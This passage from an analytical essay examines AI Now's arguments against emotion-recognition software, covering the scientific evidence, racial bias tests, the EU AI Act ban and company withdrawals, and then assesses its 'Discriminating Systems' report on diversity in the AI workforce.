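| 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

In the main example, a scowl raises the chance that a person is angry from 10% to 36%. Even if a system detected every scowl perfectly, treating each one as anger would make it wrong about nearly two in three scowling people, and it would miss 75 of the 100 angry people. Barrett and colleagues reported that, in practice, programs identified facial movements with about 90% accuracy in well-lit, posed pictures from a new database, but with less than 83% in everyday images.

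Vendors' accuracy figures can mislead for a related reason. No objective measure can yet establish that a person is angry, so researchers rely on participants' reports or observers' judgments. If a program is trained on labelled photographs and tested on others, a high score shows that it agrees with the people who labelled them, who may all be wrong about what the person in the picture felt.

### The evidence for regularity

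The strongest evidence on the other side came later, in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021) by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues. The study used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and 70% of that pattern held across 12 regions of the world. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) describes the study, done with the University of California, Berkeley, as the first worldwide analysis of everyday expressions on this scale.

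This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary or purely local. But the study linked faces to situations, without any record of what the people in the videos felt. A real pattern across millions of videos can also be a poor guide to one applicant in one interview. The categories are open to question too because, as ZME Science noted, English speakers in India labelled the training data.

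Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, addressed the language problem directly. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from 4,659 photographs and rate the results in their own languages, using 48 emotions and mental states. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The study measured what people take an expression to mean, which may differ from what the person making it feels.

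The two sides agree on more than AI Now's language suggests. Barrett and colleagues wrote that people do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. In a commentary described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Jessica Tracy and others accepted that expressions don't match six emotions one to one, but wanted researchers to measure the voice, head and body as well. The two sides still dispute how much emotion a system with those added measurements could detect, but neither position supports a product that reads one of six emotions from a single photograph. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) reported that even actors' expressions vary. When professionals posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions, only their expressions of fear,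 happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity.

### Black and white faces

AI Now's second objection rests on tests of commercial software. The best known is Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Rhue ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season through two services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players were all men looking at the camera, and they were similar in age, fitness and clothing, which removed many explanations other than race for a difference in the results.

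On average, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous. In *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, Rhue gave the example of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same score for smiling (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100) but rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13% angry.

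Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players at every level of smiling. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous mainly when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap closed as their smiles widened. So a Black applicant might have to smile more than a white one to get the same score.

Rhue did not know what any player was feeling, so the study measures a disparity rather than an error rate. It also matched players on their smiles but not on every other facial movement, so a lowered brow might explain part of the difference in some pairs. Still, it is hard to believe that Black players were twice as angry in their team portraits.

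Developers have since replaced much of the 2018 software that Rhue tested. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) tested newer models, trained on the widely used labelled face collections AffectNet and RAF-DB, on a large set of faces with more than two racial labels. The models were more likely to assign negative emotions such as anger or sadness to people who were not white or had darker skin, even when those people were smiling. The researchers also found many posed pictures in collections that were supposed to show natural expressions. This is also a problem for validity, because people who pose an emotion come much closer to the textbook face than people who feel it. These were research models, so the audit does not show how the latest commercial systems would perform.

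### If the software were accurate

Better software would weaken the first two objections. If a system could use a person's face, voice and circumstances to identify anger correctly 99 times in 100, the argument from Barrett and colleagues would no longer apply to it. The objection about unequal errors would also weaken, but only if the remaining mistakes were not concentrated in one group.

The objection about power would still apply if affect recognition were accurate. An employer who could tell which employees were resentful before a union vote would have more control over them. An applicant may also have good reasons for hiding fear or grief from an interviewer. Crawford asked in The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018), "How would a person profiled by these systems contest the result?" The person could deny the result but would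 have no payslip or medical record to disprove it.

AI Now did not develop this objection as fully as it could have. In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues worried that people might use "faulty claims" to justify abuses of power, which still ties the abuse to bad science. They cited the psychiatrist Jamie Metzl on doctors in the 1960s who diagnosed Black people with schizophrenia for supporting the civil rights movement. Those diagnoses were false, so the example shows only what powerful people can do with an invalid test. The 2019 recommendation again gives the contested science as its reason for a ban. That reason would weaken if the technology improved, although Whittaker had already told Congress that perfect accuracy would not fix facial recognition.

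An argument about power also supports a narrower ban than an argument about bad science. It applies wherever one party can punish or refuse the other, as in all four of AI Now's examples, but it gives little reason to stop people who choose to use the software on their own faces.

### HireVue, Microsoft and the case for a narrower rule

AI Now's main example in hiring was HireVue, which sells video interviewing to employers such as Hilton and Unilever. Its software analysed applicants' facial movements, tone of voice and speech, but did not show applicants their scores. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had already filed a complaint about HireVue with the FTC. A HireVue spokesperson told Reuters that the technology had helped many candidates by removing "very significant human bias" from hiring. The company said it had not seen the report, and it did not answer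 questions about the criticism.

HireVue had a point about human interviewers, who also read faces, often badly, and could keep doing so under a ban on software. But a candidate misread by one interviewer may do better with the next, while a program can make the same mistake at every employer that uses it. HireVue's reply also offered no evidence that facial movements predict good work.

Amazon defended its Rekognition service on more technical grounds. It told Reuters that the service assessed only the physical appearance of a face, and that the company did not claim it showed what the person was feeling. That description of the output is defensible, but a customer who buys a score labelled "angry" is likely to use it as a measure of anger.

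Other developers accepted legal limits on some uses but wanted to protect the rest. Charles Nduka, whose company Emteq was building emotion sensing into virtual reality headsets, told the BBC in 2019 that a camera cannot supply the context of an expression. He supported regulation but feared that a broad ban would stop medical work. Partnership on AI said the technology might help people understand their own emotions and help prevent suicide. It also cited a British poll in which only 4% approved of analysing candidates' faces for mood and personality. None of this is a strong objection to AI Now's proposed ban, which covered important decisions about people and left most other uses alone. Pain assessment is the exception, because a tool that helps nurses notice pain in patients who can't speak could be valuable if it worked.

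HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, though it continued to analyse what they said. It said its language analysis had improved so much that visual data added little, and its chief executive acknowledged that the small benefit wasn't worth the public concern.

Microsoft followed in June 2022, withdrawing emotion scores from its Face service, along with estimates of attributes such as age and gender. It gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Microsoft explained that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are and that the link between expression and feeling did not generalise across regions and groups, which was close to what the reviewers had concluded. Microsoft kept the option of using the technology in tools for disabled people, including its Seeing AI app for blind users.

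AI Now was one of several critics whose pressure HireVue must have had in mind, but neither company gave the institute as a reason.

### The European ban

The law closest to AI Now's demand is Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission extends "workplace" to recruitment and interprets the exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot justify general stress monitoring as a safety measure.

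| Use | AI Now's demand | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ban (2019) | Banned, on the Commission's reading |
| School performance | Ban (2019) | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Insurance prices | Ban (2019) | Allowed, but regulated as high-risk |
| Patient pain assessment | Ban (2019) | Outside the definition of emotion recognition |
| Policing | Stringent regulation (2018) | Allowed, but regulated as high-risk |

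The European rule does not cover pain because the Act classes it as a physical state, like fatigue. A pain detector may still have to meet the rules for medical devices. The high-risk obligations for insurance and policing do not begin until December 2027.

The definitions also differ on personality, which matters for hiring. AI Now included it in affect recognition, but the Act covers only emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban might therefore not cover a program that scored "conscientiousness" or likely job performance directly from facial movements, though the Act would still treat it as a high-risk hiring tool. The ban also does not cover software that judges mood from written text.

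Enforcement has been slow to start. National authorities could not impose fines until August 2025, six months after the ban took effect, and many governments were late in appointing those authorities. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine under Article 5(1)(f) has been widely reported. Hungary's data protection authority used older law in 2022 to fine a bank 250 million forints for using software to analyse emotion in customer service calls. The new ban would protect the bank's employees from such software, but not its customers.

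The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban. That June, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general prohibition, with exceptions for uses such as health. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban covering policing, border control, work and education, but the final compromise kept only work and education.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban: the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the weakness of the science. It lists the scientific shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". A review by Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three in the same order and almost the same words. Crawford and colleagues relied on that review, so AI Now may have helped bring it to lawmakers' attention. No known citation, testimony or official's account shows that it did, so the evidence shows only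 that the ban resembles AI Now's demand. The review is much more likely to have influenced the law.

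## "Discriminating Systems": gender and race in the AI workforce

In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) examine the people who build automated decision systems, whereas most of AI Now's NYU publications are about the people subject to them. The three spent a year on what they called a pilot study, the first stage of a planned multi-year project. The report is a literature review drawing on computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, so its figures and cases come from other people's work.

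The central claim of "Discriminating Systems" is that discrimination in AI workplaces and bias in AI products are "two versions of the same problem", and that nobody can fix one without tackling the other. The main example is an experimental Amazon tool for ranking job applicants, which was trained on the company's past hiring. It marked down résumés that mentioned an all-women's college or contained the word "women's". Engineers changed the software to treat those terms neutrally, but they couldn't be sure it would not discriminate in some other way, and Amazon dropped it. A company that relied on such a tool would hire more men, and the records of those hires could then be used to train the next version. West and colleagues call this kind of relationship a feedback loop.

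The Amazon case shows how a company's past hiring can influence a product through the data. It does not show that female engineers would have written less biased code with the same records. West and colleagues also suggest that the builders' identity matters more directly, because it affects what they notice and whom they design for, but that claim needs separate evidence.

The study is more open about its authors' interests than the 2018 annual report. A footnote says Whittaker helped organise the Google walkout, which the study presents as a promising alternative to corporate diversity schemes. The acknowledgements name Pivotal Ventures, founded by Melinda Gates, as the funder, but the passage quoting Gates on harassment in technology does not mention the connection.

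### Where the figures come from

The study's headline figures come from four kinds of source, which differ in quality. The conference figure comes from Element AI (2019), a Canadian software company, which surveyed the authors at 21 academic conferences in 2018 and reported that 18% were women. Much of the research on women in AI relies on software that guesses gender from names, according to *AI's Gender Imbalance*, a summary of such studies. West and colleagues criticised the World Economic Forum for using this method to estimate that women made up 22% of the field. They did not explain how the sources of their own, lower figures had identified women.

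The figures for women among AI research staff, 15% at Facebook and 10% at Google, come from a 2018 analysis by Wired. West and colleagues describe them as what the companies' websites show. *AI's Gender Imbalance* notes that both companies later said the analysis had understated the share of women, but neither provided a corrected figure.

The figure for professors comes from the 2018 edition of the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University. Campus Technology's *Intro AI, Machine Learning Courses Wooing More Students* (2018) reported that the index put men at 80% of AI professors, but only at a selection of universities. West and colleagues give the figure once as 80% and twice as "more than 80%". AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) supports the stronger wording. It found that women held 16.1% of tenure-track AI posts at 17 universities,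 which leaves men with about 84%.

The figures on race are the least suited to their purpose. West and colleagues wrote that the picture was "even worse" for Black workers than for women, citing company reports that Black workers made up 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. But these percentages cover whole companies, including sales and office staff, while the figures for women cover AI researchers. Women are also about half of the US population and Black people about 13%, so each percentage needs to be compared with that group's share of the population.

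| Company | Women among AI research staff | Relative to population share | Black employees, whole company | Relative to population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10% | 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.19 |
| Facebook | 15% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.31 |

A score of 1 would mean that a group's share of the jobs matched its share of the population. By this rough measure the two groups were about equally underrepresented, so the published figures don't support "even worse". The claim may still be true, because the first company reports, in 2014, showed that women and people of colour were particularly scarce in technical and leadership roles. The Black share of AI staff was therefore probably lower than the company-wide figure. West and colleagues also quote Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of the group Black in AI, who counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a leading AI conference in 2016. This is one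 person's count at one event, but it is specific to AI, unlike the company-wide figures.

### What has changed since 2019

Men still dominate AI research. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024) found a low proportion of women among authors at every AI conference it studied. The 2026 AI Index reports that men dominate authorship and invention in every country it covers, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool*.

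The figures for new graduates are more precise. According to AI Index (2026), women earned 27% of US bachelor's degrees in subjects related to AI software in 2024, 36% of master's degrees and 31% of doctorates. They earned nearly 60% of all US degrees. Black and Hispanic students were underrepresented at every level. Women's shares of the AI-related degrees are higher than the 18% that West and colleagues cite for computer science majors in 2015, but the new category also includes subjects such as applied mathematics, so the difference does not measure progress.

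Partnership on AI reviewed the companies' diversity data up to 2021 and found that the workforce had become more diverse over the previous few years but was still far from representative. Newer figures are harder to get because three of the largest employers have stopped publishing them.

### The pipeline model

The pipeline model is the view that a field lacks diversity because too few women and minority candidates train for it. If that is right, employers can do little but wait for schools and universities to train more of them. Facebook's head of diversity made this argument in 2016, writing that representation would depend on more people gaining skills through public education.

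West and colleagues objected that the research behind the model consists mainly of surveys of students, often in small samples or at a single university, and usually covers gender but not race. They also noted that its advice is mostly for computer science departments, so companies can cite it without changing anything themselves. They argued that a larger supply of graduates won't help much if employers then lose them, and almost half of the women who go into technology eventually leave, more than double the rate for men. Partnership on AI's *After the Offer* later studied why people leave AI teams.

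The study's direct answer to Facebook was that 91 large Silicon Valley companies employed higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial staff that year. Facebook could therefore have done better with the graduates available, but not every company could necessarily have done so at once, since they were competing for the same people.

West and colleagues also found that companies did not act as though they believed in the pipeline explanation. A survey of 32 leading technology companies showed that only $335,000 of their $500 million in philanthropic giving in 2017, less than 0.1 per cent, went to programmes for women and girls of colour.

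But the study's own figures suggest that the pipeline explains a good deal. If women were 18% of computer science majors in 2015, a research group with 15% women is not far below the supply. West and colleagues could reply that the supply depends on how institutions treat women, and their example of Carnegie Mellon University supports this. The university stopped requiring programming experience for admission to computer science and looked for leadership experience instead. The number of women enrolling rose dramatically, with no drop in grades or test scores. But Carnegie Mellon was widening the pipeline, so the example supports working on supply as well as on the workplace.

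The most careless passage concerns opponents of diversity programmes. Google fired the engineer James Damore in 2017 after he wrote a memo partly attributing the shortage of women to biology. Some of his supporters argued that a shortage of qualified candidates made diversity hiring unfair. West and colleagues reply that there are ample qualified candidates, but they cite only two press articles. They also connect Damore's reasoning to software that purportedly reads character from faces, since both treat social differences as biological.

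### Twelve recommendations

In earlier annual reports, AI Now had asked companies for workforce figures and a broader approach to inclusion. The eight workplace recommendations in "Discriminating Systems" (2019) are more detailed. Companies should publish pay, including bonuses and shares, by race and gender for every job category, and report how many harassment and discrimination claims they receive and what they do about them. They should recruit beyond elite universities, explain how they decide the level at which someone starts, and tie executives' rewards to hiring and keeping underrepresented staff. The pay goals should also cover contract and temporary workers, who should have routes into permanent jobs. West and colleagues also wanted more women and people of colour in senior posts, and more diversity in university departments and on conference committees.

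The rule on starting levels is the most useful of these because ordinary pay comparisons can miss the problem. If a company hires a woman with senior skills into a junior job and pays her the same as the junior men, its pay report will show no gap.

Four further recommendations deal with AI systems. Organisations should disclose where they use AI and for what purpose. Another recommendation repeats the annual reports' call for trials, outside audits and monitoring. Researchers studying bias should draw on more disciplines and examine how people use a system in practice. Risk assessments should cover whether to build the system at all.

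None of the twelve recommendations connects the list on workforce discrimination with the list on product bias. If the two are one problem, one would expect "Discriminating Systems" to include advice on how a more diverse staff should take part in testing a system or deciding whether to build it, but it doesn't.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Researchers can test whether the identity of a system's builders affects its bias. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical information found on a job application, and then apply it to 20,000 new people. Most were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were experienced freelancers. The scores came from an international test of adult skills, so the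 researchers could compare all 8.2 million predictions with real results.

The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrepresentative sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Unrepresentative sample | Reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Unrepresentative sample | Reminder and a plain guide to correcting the sample |

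They also had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, so any difference in a pair's scores had to come from gender.

Biased data caused most of the bias. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic. The guide reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

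Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. The result is more convincing for gender than for race, because 29% of the engineers (well over 100 people) were women, while only about 5% (roughly 20 people) were Black or Latino. If those 20 were evenly spread, each experimental group had about five, which is too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

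Mixed teams did have one advantage, in that averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions, because two men's prediction errors were more likely to resemble each other than a man's and a woman's. If two programs have the same typical error *s*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the average of the two has a typical error of *s* × √((1 + *r*)/2). For example, if each program is typically wrong by 10 points, the average is typically wrong by 8.7 points with a correlation of 0.5, and by 7.1 with no correlation.

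But averaging cannot remove an error that both programs share. If both learned from data that scores women five points too low, their average will also be five points too low for women. A mixed team can therefore make a system more accurate without reducing its bias.

### How much of the argument survives

The experiment weakens the claim that reducing bias in a system requires a more diverse workforce, because better data reduced bias without any change in who wrote the code. A company with a biased product and a limited budget should probably start with the data.

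The finding fits the Amazon case well, where the bias also came from the records. But it does not address who chooses the data and the project. Cowgill's engineers worked alone, with a task and data that others had given them. They could not collect a better sample, consult the people they were scoring or refuse the job. In a company, someone makes those choices, and West and colleagues' argument is most plausible when applied to them.

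"Discriminating Systems" describes one such case, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, both Black women, tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. They built a more balanced set of photographs to measure the problem. Someone else could have done this, but the companies selling the systems apparently had not. Nesta, a British research foundation, found that AI papers with at least one female author tended to be more applied and socially aware, with terms such as "fairness" and "health" standing out. Women may influence what a team studies, or they may more often join teams already working on such subjects.

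West and colleagues doubted that hiring alone would be enough. They asked whether a more diverse staff would "necessarily address the deeper structural challenges", and warned against merely diversifying a privileged class of engineers. The case for fair pay and protection from harassment doesn't depend on the experiment either, because employees are entitled to both regardless of how they affect the product.

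### Company reports and federal policy

Some of the changes that West and colleagues wanted had begun before their study. Google had ended forced arbitration for full-time employees, and Microsoft had agreed to publish figures on employees' complaints, after protests at both companies.

Some of the largest technology companies have since stopped publishing data on the diversity of their workforces. Google, Meta and others began publishing diversity reports in 2014 under pressure from campaigners such as the Reverend Jesse Jackson, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). ("DEI" stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) Meta's last report came out in 2024 and covered its 2023 workforce, according to Gazetteer SF's *DEI is dead in the water after Amazon, Meta decisions*. Microsoft published its last in October 2024 and decided against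 one for 2025, according to Turner's *Microsoft Drops 2025 Diversity Report Amid Wider DEI Retreat*. Google has stopped too, while Apple, Amazon and Nvidia continued to publish data, according to SightsIn Plus' *Google, Microsoft and Meta end decade of diversity transparency*. West and colleagues compared figures on Black employees from the same three companies that stopped, so nobody can now update that comparison from the companies' own reports.

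In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to close their diversity programmes and revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action. He also told agencies to make contractors certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. Two weeks later, Google told employees it would no longer have "aspirational goals" for representation, according to Bloomberg's *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era* (2025). When Gazetteer SF asked Meta about future reports, a spokesperson said it depended on "the legal & policy landscape".

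*Discriminating Systems* has one documented case of influence, in voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's playbook for managing AI risks recommends that a diverse team inform decisions throughout a system's life, and suggests hiring policies to produce one. The references for that advice include *Discriminating Systems* and the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, which does not support the idea that diverse engineers write less biased code. But NIST gives a different reason for wanting diverse teams: they share ideas and assumptions more openly, which can reveal problems. Neither the experiment nor the literature review tested that.

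The citation shows that NIST's staff used the study, but they also list several other works on diverse teams and might have given the same advice without it. The advice may not last. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and NIST says on its website that an update is under way.
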